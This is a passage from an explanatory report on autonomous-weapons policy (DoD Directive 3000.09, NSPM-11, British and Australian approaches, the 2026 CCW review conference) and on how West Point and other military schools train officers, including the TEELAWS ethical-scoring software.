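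The Department of Defense replaced this version in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on the 2015 account of human control, had by then become the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy and worked on the revision. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), the new version took account of advances in AI, created a senior oversight group and clarified which office does what. It also added the five ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020. According to the same article, Horowitz told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

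The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon described one that needed no further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 definition omits "human", but this is less alarming than it looks because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

Scharre and Horowitz each worked on a version of the directive, so it unsurprisingly resembles their joint account of control, which calls for informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators. Both have the same weakness, because neither specifies how much information or training is enough.

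### Approval instead of prohibition

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires developers to get permission for autonomous weapons but bans none. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before troops receive it, it needs a second approval from the policy chief, the vice chairman and the head of purchasing. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, operating environment or intended targets restarts the process.

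Some weapons skip this senior review and go through the ordinary purchasing rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment such as missiles and drones;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
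- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

An autonomous weapon that picked out people would therefore need the senior officials' approval, which they would be free to give. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz told reporters in 2023. He added that it does not cover the laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments that come before formal development.

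This approach has some merit. A gun that fires automatically at mortar rounds may protect everyone on a base better than one that waits for a tired sergeant to act, and nobody in 2012 could have listed which later inventions would offer a similar benefit. But the limits depend on a handful of officials, all of whom work for a department that wants the weapons. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because it is an internal instruction.

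The approval rules apply to commanders as well as developers. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption without approval. A crew can run C-RAM automatically against mortar rounds without senior review while a sergeant sits at the console ready to halt the gun. If the sergeant walks off and leaves it in automatic mode, or if someone changes the settings so that it fires at people near the fence, the weapon is no longer exempt, even if no engineer has touched it. Someone on that base, probably a captain or a major rather than a combatant commander, has to know where the exemption ends.

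### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive's central phrase is about design. Developers must build weapons that let commanders and their crews apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

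Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version defines "appropriate". Just Security says the vagueness is deliberate because, as the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016, the right level of judgement varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security reads the standard as a risk calculation based on the weapon's function, the time available, the environment and how the weapon might fail. This is sensible, but it leaves the difficult part, deciding what level of judgement is appropriate, to the person doing the calculation.

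The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. The captain's loitering munition met that requirement, striking in the eighteenth minute of thirty and inside the square she had drawn, but it hit a family. The error was in the choice of target, and the directive relies on testing and on her knowledge of the weapon to prevent that.

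Officials do not always describe the standard accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official says the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule. It defines weapons that attack without a human in the loop and sets out how officials may approve them. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It notes that no reports contradict this, but that the Pentagon has never stated it directly. A cadet who learned the policy from press statements would think the rule stricter than it is.

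### What operators and commanders must know

The two clauses in the directive that deal most directly with training apply to the heads of the military services, the commander of special operations and the heads of the defence agencies.

One clause requires them to certify that operators have trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise appropriate judgement and use the weapon with care under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The other requires them to set up training and review it periodically, so that commanders as well as operators understand how the weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and its limits. This understanding has to hold "under realistic operational conditions", including when an enemy interferes.

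For the captain, these clauses are more useful than the central phrase. Enemy jamming cut her link, and jamming is a kind of interference her training should have covered. She should have known before launch that she might lose the ability to recall the munition, what it would do then, and how well it could tell a covered lorry from a launcher. If her service had taught her none of this, the people who ran the training would be partly responsible for the failure.

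The directive assigns related duties to other offices. The under secretary for personnel sets policy for training individuals, units and staffs on these weapons. The research chief develops certification and courses for the people who test them. Combatant commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its operators' training, which seems to rule out giving it to a crew trained on a different model. The rules on controls also depend on training, because displays need only be "readily understandable to trained operators".

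The directive requires certification for operators, but commanders need only "understand" the system, and the directive does not require anyone to check that they do. In many attacks, the commander makes the most important decision by approving the area, time and type of target, and the operator carries it out. The directive also sets no training hours, syllabus or pass mark. It gives the academies no role and never mentions ethics courses, although the AI principles it incorporates require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from all personnel. A service could probably comply by offering a good technical course and a legal briefing. The directive leaves the services to decide whether officers also need practice in moral reasoning to exercise "appropriate" judgement.

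Another gap is software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The directive covers only weapon systems, so its training clauses may not apply to an intelligence officer who approves a list of targets from such a program. CSIS argues that the definition should extend to software that selects targets and commands the weapons that strike them. Under that proposal, the definition would still depend on whether the software acts without further human intervention, so it might not cover a program that only advises. The users of such a program could need training at least as much as the drone crews do.

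### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the one to follow.

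The memorandum gives some idea of the policy an update would have to fit. Its main aim is speed, and it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI. It also requires that the AI they adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, that definition is hard for a weapon that has lost contact to meet. Nobody could monitor or correct the captain's munition after the jamming began. Whoever drafts an update could answer that the requirement is about design, and that a munition with a working radio was controllable when it left the factory.

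Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command. CSIS takes this as support for holding commanders accountable for targeting software too. But the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of American citizens, not civilians in a war zone. The memorandum mentions those civilians only in its opening, which notes that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them.

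The memorandum also ordered the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence to develop an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days. Staff are to learn to use AI systems in line with the relevant guidance and to keep up with what the latest systems can and cannot do. This could help with one of the captain's problems, overconfidence in the software. The order does not mention the law of armed conflict or ethics, though the guidance may cover both.

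Opinions differ on how much the update will change. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), warned clients of a potentially radical change in the American approach. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. His argument is more reassuring about failures that kill a weapon's own crew than about mistakes that harm foreign civilians.

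Yearly reviews also create a problem for teachers, because the directive a cadet studies in her first year could change three times before she graduates. An academy might do better to teach her how to read such a text and what to ask about a new weapon than to have her memorise the exemptions.

### Congress and the Anthropic dispute

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within days of the memorandum. His office published his warning that an update could shorten testing, weaken safeguards or reduce the human judgement that commanders and operators exercise. In his letter, Gallego (2026) argued that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that a host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked the Pentagon to explain by June 26 how it would prevent attacks on its own troops, what protected civilians in host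 countries, whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm in its new autonomous warfare group. He had heard nothing when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he wrote.

His first concern, friendly fire, rarely comes up in the philosophical debate, but it may matter more to the officers who have to use these weapons. It also belongs in their training, because a crew that cannot predict what a weapon will do near friendly vehicles is in the same position as the captain above the road.

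Other senators want the law to require human judgement. The Senate's 2026 version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. When NOTUS reported on the bill in June, it had not reached the Senate floor.

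A statute would be harder to change than a directive, and because the bill covers the *planning* of attacks, it would extend further than the directive, to software that only recommends targets. But it borrows the Pentagon's phrase and, as NOTUS points out, does not explain what the judgement would look like, so it would not help an officer who was unsure how much judgement was appropriate under the directive. Horowitz still favours legislation that puts a human at the centre of decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, doubts that any policy will last, because new inventions may overtake it within six months. His objection seems stronger against detailed technical rules than against a rule about who decides.

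The AI company Anthropic wanted a firmer limit than the directive provides, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026, the department adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

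The company had an understandable reason to want the clause, even if one thinks that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how armies use their weapons. American policy allows officials to approve a fully autonomous weapon, so only the contract ruled one out. NSPM-11 later ended such contractual limits by requiring agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or restrict an AI system on which the forces depend. For commanders, any limit on such a weapon must now come from the law, their orders or their own judgement.

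### British and Australian wordings

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set on the weapon's operation beforehand. The captain could plausibly have met the British standard, since she chose the square, the half-hour and the type of target. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", and the policy does not list the contexts in which limits alone are enough.

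The British policy on training is general. One of its principles is that people should understand AI systems at a level that suits their role, including the benefits and limits of the systems they work with. This principle covers commanders as well as operators, which is an advantage over the American certification clause. But the British policy has no equivalent clause, so nobody has to sign a statement that a particular crew is ready.

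Australia has described its approach to the Geneva talks as a "system of control". In a 2019 paper, it set out stages running from legal review and design, through testing and training, to the rules for a particular operation and an evaluation afterwards. Human control is the sum of what people do at all these stages, so no single stage has to provide all of it. This resembles the extended decision process of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Both are attractive because a closed road or a better rule of engagement can make up for imperfect software.

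It also has a danger. When many people share control across many stages, each may assume that somebody else supplied the important part.

A unit that wanted to avoid this would need to turn the policies into a written order. None of the three governments sets figures for such an order, but their standards suggest what it would contain. For the captain's launch, it might cover:

- **People:** which operators have certified training on this version of the munition, and which officer may authorise a launch.
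- **Limits:** the type of target, the area and the time, with the oldest pictures of the area that the officer may rely on.
- **Lost contact:** what the munition does when jamming cuts the link, and whether the unit may launch at all if it expects jamming.
- **Reasons to stop:** what would make the attack unlawful or unwise, such as traffic on the valley road, and who watches for it.
- **Afterwards:** who collects the munition's records and reports a mistake.

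Filling in such an order tests an officer's judgement. If she writes "thirty minutes" because the battery lasts that long, she has not thought about the road. An instructor could learn a lot by asking her why she did not write "ten minutes".

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, which state that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. A report that government experts adopted in 2023 recommends that states, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and provide "appropriate training and instructions for human operators". The report leaves the content of that training to each state and, like the American certification clause, refers to operators rather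 than commanders.

The experts then worked on a fuller draft, which by 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American noun, "judgement", with the campaigners' noun, "control", and puts the British adjective in front. Diplomats could all find their own word in it, much as they could with "meaningful human control" ten years earlier. In September 2026 the group finally adopted a report, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down after pressure from both countries. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, which may colour his account, but it is unusually detailed about the wording.

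The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW had to decide what to do next. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) gave its dates as November 16 to 20, but it ran into the early hours of Saturday 21. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Because the CCW decides by consensus, supporters had to keep weakening the proposal to keep every state in the talks. On Friday the text offered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning it became a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone from the text.

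The outcome is a two-year mandate for the group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. Switzerland's ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward", Jurist reported. Løvold regards it as a failure that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto over any binding rule. Both descriptions are fair. The experts may still write a binding protocol, an option no earlier mandate had given them so explicitly, but any one of the treaty's 128 states can block its adoption.

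The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, in line with its own directive, which leaves the right amount of judgement to the circumstances and to senior officials. Russia argues that the existing law of armed conflict already governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Distinction and proportionality apply whatever the weapon, but the general rule against attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm does not specify how old a commander's pictures may be, or whether she may launch when she expects to lose the link.

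On the conference's last scheduled day, Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported the US treasury secretary's account of talks between the American and Chinese presidents. It matters that the two countries with the most advanced AI accept that humans should be involved. But mere involvement sets a very low standard for officers, since the person in Horowitz and Scharre's closed room, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, is involved in every attack.

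### The case for a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and their allies argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, without automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may overstate the support, since Jurist describes the 98 as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one.

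The Red Cross has made the most concrete proposal. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on using autonomous weapons against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kind of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wants a human to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. After the conference it said it "regrets" the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

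These rules would have changed the captain's decision more than any national policy does. Her munition was meant for rocket launchers, so the ban on targeting people would not have applied. But the Red Cross would confine such weapons to places without civilians, and the valley had a public road, so civilians could have entered at any time. She also could not switch the munition off once the jamming started. Under the Red Cross rules she would probably have had to keep it on the ground or choose a weapon that someone could steer. Her training could then be simpler, because she would need to recognise a forbidden situation and would have less to weigh. A critic would reply that the launcher would meanwhile have kept shelling her brigade, and that a rule made for the most dangerous cases would also apply in an empty valley.

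Human Rights Watch bases its case partly on gaps in accountability and partly on distrust of voluntary policy. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), it calls the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may go too far, since the dispute was also about who sets the limits, and the directive's reviews and training duties stayed in force. But the broader worry is reasonable, because a government can change its own safeguards whenever it wants, and NSPM-11 showed how quickly a president can order a new version.

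Løvold thinks that serious states will now have to look outside the CCW for a treaty. There is a precedent in the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which supporters negotiated outside the consensus rule. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still shape what other armies teach their officers, but it would not bind the forces with the largest programmes.

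### The texts side by side

These documents all show what governments require or propose, which may differ from what their forces do. The American directive requires the services to certify operators, but it does not show how many are certified, how good the courses are or whether certified operators make better decisions. The reviews are also hard to check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

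| Text | Phrase for the human role | Legal force | Training duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Binds the department, which can rewrite it | Certify operators; teach operators and commanders the weapon's limits |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | AI must be "controllable"; commanders stay accountable | Binds US agencies; gives nobody a right to sue | Create an AI curriculum for national security staff |
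| British policy (2022) | Context-appropriate human involvement | Ministry policy | Give people an understanding that suits their role |
| Australian paper (2019) | System of control | Statement of national practice | Training is one stage of control |
| CCW experts' report (2023) | Human responsibility; limits on use | Not binding | Train and instruct operators "when necessary" |
| CCW instrument (drafting in 2027 and 2028) | Undecided; a 2025 draft had "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Undecided | Undecided |

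## Course reports from West Point and other military schools

Directive 3000.09 leaves the content of training to the armed services, so finding out what officers learn about autonomous weapons requires looking at the schools. Some of the fullest accounts are about the United States Military Academy at West Point, which prepares cadets to become Army officers. In 2019 cadets there programmed small armed robots in a philosophy course, and in 2026 cadets in the same course tested software that scores decisions about autonomous weapons. Other schools offer certificates or supply discussion materials. Officers and lecturers have also proposed much training that no school appears to run yet.

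### Tanks and balloons

Second-year cadets at West Point take PY201, a course in philosophy and ethical reasoning. In 2019 Major Scott Parsons taught three of his classes a three-week unit on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). The unit ended in the academy's robotics centre, where its director, Christopher Korpela, and two other engineers spent several lessons teaching the cadets to program robots. The cadets then used the robots to fight mock battles.

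A reporter from the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, watched a class that year. The robot was a tank about as tall as a drinks can, with a metal spear and a thumbnail-sized camera. It stood in a miniature arena among balloons coloured to represent enemy fighters or civilians. The cadets wrote a program that told the tank which balloons to attack. Once started, the tank found a red balloon with its camera, drove at it without further instructions and burst it. The cadets then changed the program to make the tank more or less aggressive and ran it again, aiming to kill the fighters with as little harm as possible to civilians.

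Some cadets worried that a breeze from the air conditioning might push a civilian balloon onto the tank's spear, so they began by making the tank turn around whenever it detected a civilian, even if that meant letting a fighter go. Others wrote bolder programs, and some of their tanks burst civilian balloons along with the fighters.

Each program contains a moral position, whether or not its author intended one. A cadet whose tank turns away from every civilian has in effect decided that no military gain justifies even a slight risk to a bystander, which is stricter than the law of armed conflict. A cadet whose tank bursts whatever is in front of it has ignored the principle of distinction. The result appears within seconds, so an instructor can immediately ask the cadet to defend the program.

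The exercise also makes one person both programmer and commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven feared that responsibility could get lost between these two roles, and a cadet whose own code bursts the wrong balloon sees the problem from both sides. Few officers will ever write the code for their weapons, though, so the exercise may only teach them to be wary of software that has worked before.

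The balloons leave out much of what makes real decisions hard. Their colour shows which ones are fighters, whereas the captain's munition in the valley could not tell a rocket launcher from a lorry. The balloons also don't surrender or pick up rifles, and no enemy jams a radio link.

Korpela told the reporter that he considered such weapons inevitable and wanted future officers to be ready for them. He liked the bang of a bursting balloon because it "makes it a little more real". Parsons wanted cadets to think hard about whether they were killing the right people. He said some of them "maybe program too much ethics in there" and end up killing nobody. Both men had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they saw soldiers make bad decisions about whom to shoot after losing close friends, and they pointed out that machines do not get emotional.

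The cadets were warier than their enthusiastic teachers. They had made their tanks quite efficient, but many doubted that such weapons were ready for the field. Cameron Thompson, a cadet from Colorado, called the tank "a liability" because commanders would have to answer for what it did, and he thought few people wanted to be the first to try one in a real environment. The cadets' disagreement with their teachers is mildly encouraging, but the reporter spoke to only some of them, and nobody seems to have recorded what they thought before the unit. About 100 cadets had taken part by the time the account appeared in 2021.

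### The arguments behind the exercise

Korpela, Larkin and colleagues (2019) describe what they taught in a short paper, *How Robots and Autonomous Weapon Systems are Changing the Norms and Laws*. They list the questions they put to cadets, such as whether the law should let machines decide to kill and who bears responsibility when they do. They also ask whether autonomous weapons would be more discriminate and proportional than humans "due to" being more precise and making fewer mistakes. This question is less open because it assumes both advantages, and a cadet could reasonably ask for evidence of them before answering.

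Korpela and colleagues also presented cadets with the argument that America's likely enemies accept few legal or ethical limits, so the United States has to develop and use autonomous weapons itself. They accepted that taking people out of the loop damages responsibility, human dignity and the warrior's ethos, and asked cadets to consider a compromise. Under it, a state that respects rights would be reluctant to choose full autonomy but would do so if an autocratic enemy threatened to annihilate it. This is a serious position that philosophers of war have long discussed as "supreme emergency". Cadets would also need to hear the reply that governments tend to see emergencies too soon and too often.

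The "early findings" at the end of the paper are the instructors' own views that just war theory may need revision and that engineers should work with ethicists. The paper does not report any cadets' answers or a comparison with a class that never saw the robots.

Korpela was still working with PY201 when he appeared on the academy's podcast, Inside West Point, in the episode *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023). By then he described the machine as a soldier's teammate. At a checkpoint, for example, a robot might take the risk of approaching a stranger and go through the steps short of lethal force, but its programming would prevent it from using lethal force. He said that none of his collaborators intended to transfer agency to a machine and that no commander wants a weapon nobody can control. He also speculated that within twenty years it might be a war crime to fire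 an ordinary artillery shell, because nobody can call it back. That would reverse Horowitz and Scharre's point about the catapult.

### TEELAWS

West Point's newer project is Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (TEELAWS), which the academy's Department of Law and Philosophy is developing with Perceptronics Solutions, a Californian software company. According to West Point's *Cadet and Faculty Philosophy Research Projects*, it is meant to teach people to work with AI-enabled machines while keeping appropriate levels of human judgement. Three final-year cadets, Boston Graf, Maksymilian Olszowka and Ezra Bardales, worked on it in 2026 as their capstone project, and instructors tested it in PY201. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes how it works.

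The project began in August 2024 with a review of what others had written about using these weapons responsibly. The cadets wanted to know under what conditions a commander could exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the American directive demands but does not define. Their answer was a theory of moral agency, a list of what a commander must know and be able to do in order to count as the one making the decision. It has four parts, and each corresponds to a part of the software:

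- **Understanding** means knowing what the weapon can and cannot do, along with the relevant facts of the situation. Cadets learn this from lessons before they play.
- **Appreciation** is the part that Bartelt leaves unexplained.
- **Choice** is the decision itself, which cadets make in tactical decision games. In these short exercises an officer must decide what to do in a described battlefield situation and defend the choice.
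- **Reasoning** comes afterwards, when cadets reflect on what they did with the help of coaching from the software and discuss it in class.

Doctors and lawyers use the same four terms to judge whether a patient can consent to treatment. There, appreciation means grasping that the information applies to oneself. A patient may understand that untreated gangrene kills and still not believe that her own foot is in danger. If the cadets meant something similar, appreciation is a useful addition. The captain might have been able to recite that her munition confuses covered lorries with launchers, but not have considered that the valley in front of her had a road that lorries might use.

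The comparison with patients also shows that the standard is modest. A patient who passes the test may make her own decisions, even foolish ones. Similarly, a commander who understands, appreciates, chooses and reasons is responsible for the attack and can fairly be held to account for it, but meeting all four parts of the standard does not guarantee that the attack is ethical. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted the same consequence for their account of control.

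In the games, cadets decide how to use autonomous weapons together with human teams, given the enemy and the surroundings. The main tool for this is what the cadets call a tension table. A single decision, such as mounting an ambush, contains many smaller tasks, and the table shows whether the weapon, a soldier or the commander does each of them. Cadets then check whether each task they have given the weapon is one it can actually do. An invented table for the captain's attack might look like this:

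| Subtask | Who does it | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the area and the thirty minutes | Captain | Yes, but she relies on pictures from that morning |
| Find large vehicles in the valley | Munition | Yes |
| Tell a launcher from a covered lorry | Munition | No, the software confuses them |
| Watch the road for civilians | Nobody | No |
| Call off the attack if civilians arrive | Captain, by radio | Not once the enemy jams the link |

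Filling in the middle column takes a few minutes and would have exposed the fault in her plan before launch. An instructor could do it with only a pencil. The exercise seems a better use of a cadet's time than arguing about whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, because the answer can differ for every row.

### How the score works

After a game, the software gives each course of action an "ethical score". It calculates the score with what its developers call a Bayesian Ethical Decision-Making Model, named after Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Graf roughly summarized the method to Bartelt as dividing the new information by the old.

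An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 80% likely to be lawful. A sensor then examines it. The sensor raises a flag for 90% of lawful targets, but it also wrongly flags 30% of unlawful ones. It flags this one. To find the new probability, picture 100 such targets:

1. Of the 100, 80 are lawful and 20 are not.
2. The sensor flags 72 of the 80 lawful targets, which is 90% of them.
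3. It also flags 6 of the 20 unlawful targets, which is 30%.
4. That makes 78 flagged targets, of which 72 are lawful. 72 divided by 78 is about 92%.

As a formula:

P(lawful, given a flag) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92

If the officer starts with only 40% confidence that a target is lawful, the sensor flags 36 of the 40 lawful targets and 18 of the 60 unlawful ones, so a flagged target has a 67% chance (36 out of 54) of being lawful. With the same sensor, one flagged target in three would be a mistake, compared with one in thirteen when the officer starts at 80%. An officer who hears only that the sensor catches 90% of lawful targets could easily miss this. A missing flag also matters, because it lowers a starting probability of 80% to 36%.

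TEELAWS uses sensitivity analysis to identify which features of the situation most affected the score, and bases its coaching on them. Changing the invented numbers one at a time shows how this works. If engineers improve the sensor so that it wrongly flags 10% of unlawful targets instead of 30%, the answer rises from 92% to 97%. If the officer's starting figure drops from 80% to 40% instead, the answer falls by 25 points. The officer should therefore ask where the 80% came from before asking for a better sensor. Bartelt does not give the model's actual inputs or numbers.

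The source of the starting figure is also the weak point. Sometimes the figure rests on good records, such as a unit's checks of hundreds of similar vehicles, but in war it will more often be someone's impression turned into a number. Bayes' rule combines such numbers correctly but cannot make them more accurate. It can also mislead when the evidence overlaps. If the same sensor flags the same target twice, a careless calculation would raise the probability from 92% to 97%, although the second reading may only repeat the first one's mistake.

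### Does a legal score measure ethics?

Graf explained the ethical score as a measure of how well a course of action adheres to the principles of the law of armed conflict, while Bartelt describes it as how confident the model is that the action complies with the law. A score of 92% could therefore mean that an attack comes close to meeting the law's requirements, or that it is probably lawful. If the score is only the probability that an attack is lawful, it leaves out how bad a mistake would be, so a mistaken shot at an empty lorry could have the same score as one at a lorry full of families.

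On either reading, the score measures legality, which is narrower than ethics. Shelling retreating soldiers ten minutes before a ceasefire that both sides have announced is lawful even if their deaths achieve next to nothing, but many people would call it wrong. Kevin Schieman, who teaches at West Point, thinks it obvious that someone can follow the law and still act immorally. But in *LAWS and the Law* (2022), he says the ability to follow the law is arguably necessary for any acceptable use of autonomous weapons. On that view, a legal score at least measures something a moral commander needs.

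Schieman is mainly concerned with whether machines could follow the law, which he finds harder than it looks. The treaty rule on attacks at sea or in the air requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The rule can be very strict or permit almost anything, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. People learn what "reasonable" means from their community, and they usually apply it without being able to write down how. He does not think these problems are insoluble for engineers. Still, they apply to any program that scores legality, because somebody had to decide what "reasonable" or "excessive" should mean in the model, and a cadet who looks only at the total score will not see that decision.

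*Supporting Ethical Decision-Making for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2024), an article that Perceptronics lists on its website, describes a Bayesian model in which people set the ethical preferences and thresholds according to the laws of war and tactical criteria. A class could learn a lot by setting these values. If one cadet wants 95% confidence before a strike and another accepts 80%, they will have to explain why, and both may change their minds when the instructor moves the target from a desert to a town.

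Attempts to quantify military ethics predate TEELAWS. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) used US Army-funded research on a "metric of evil", intended to help commanders and eventually to let robots make ethical judgements themselves. *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) presented a model that rated courses of action by their relative ethical violation, separately from their military effectiveness. TEELAWS has a more modest aim, because the law of war is at least written down. It might attract less criticism if the developers called the result a legal score.

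The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is attempting something similar for machines. Through its ASIMOV project, which began in October 2024, it is looking for ways to measure how well an autonomous system follows human values in a particular kind of mission. West Point hosted one of the project's milestone events. Schieman advises the DARPA team, which is probably good for the project because Schieman has written about how hard the problem is.

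Graf's team also sees ethics and tactics as compatible. Graf told Bartelt that in most cases the ethical decision is also the best tactical one. Parsons assumed a trade-off in the remark about programming in too much ethics, so the two West Point projects start from different assumptions. Graf's view has some merit, since an officer who kills a family on the road has wasted a munition and may have turned the district against her. He observed that a standard Army order covers civilian considerations but has no section on the ethics of the plan, and he wants officers to address ethics while they plan the mission. A course should still spend time on the exceptions, such as when the lawful and decent choice means letting the launcher fire again, because cadets learn from them what they are prepared to give up.

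### Judgement or deference

A score could teach cadets to think, or only to raise the score, a problem familiar to anyone who has marked exams. If the display turns green at 92%, some cadets will adjust their plans until they reach that score, and they may learn more about the model than about war. Automation bias could make this worse.

Major Grace Ryan, the instructor who advises the team, answers that the software prepares cadets "to best use their judgment when they are making any decision". She says the coaching helped her classes discuss which legal and ethical considerations they had used, how these fitted the mission and their tolerance for risk, and whether the weapon could do what they had asked of it. Knowing these things, she argues, lets cadets delegate tasks properly and stay responsible for the result. Graf likewise thinks the tool's strength is that it gets people to start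 thinking about context, which they must understand to decide whether to call for fire near civilians.

Cadets make their first choice before the coaching and discussion, so they cannot defer to the score when making it. With the same software, an instructor can teach judgement by asking a cadet to explain why the model is wrong, or something closer to obedience by reading out the scores and moving on to the next game.

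The article on the Bayesian model gives more reason for concern. It starts from the claim that people lack the "cognitive bandwidth and processing speed" to make ethical decisions in real time, and that trustworthy AI will have to support them. The model produces a strike or no-strike score and recommends ways to reduce uncertainty, and the article says it may eventually be used in actual operations. A lieutenant who learned to discuss the score in a classroom might then receive it as a recommendation in the field, with no instructor and no time for discussion. The article reports successful first trials of the model and its user display, but even a good display would not prove that users can tell when to overrule the model.

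Katsarov (2026), in *AI‑Driven Simulation For Officer Training*, argues that many existing simulations follow scripts, so trainees learn the expected procedure instead of adapting to what happens. He proposes using AI to vary the scenarios and simulate a thinking enemy, but warns that officers may come to rely too much on algorithmic advice. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education* (2026), borrow three terms from medicine for what can go wrong when students hand their thinking to AI: deskilling (losing a skill), mis-skilling (picking up wrong habits from the AI), and never-skilling (failing to acquire the skill in the first place).

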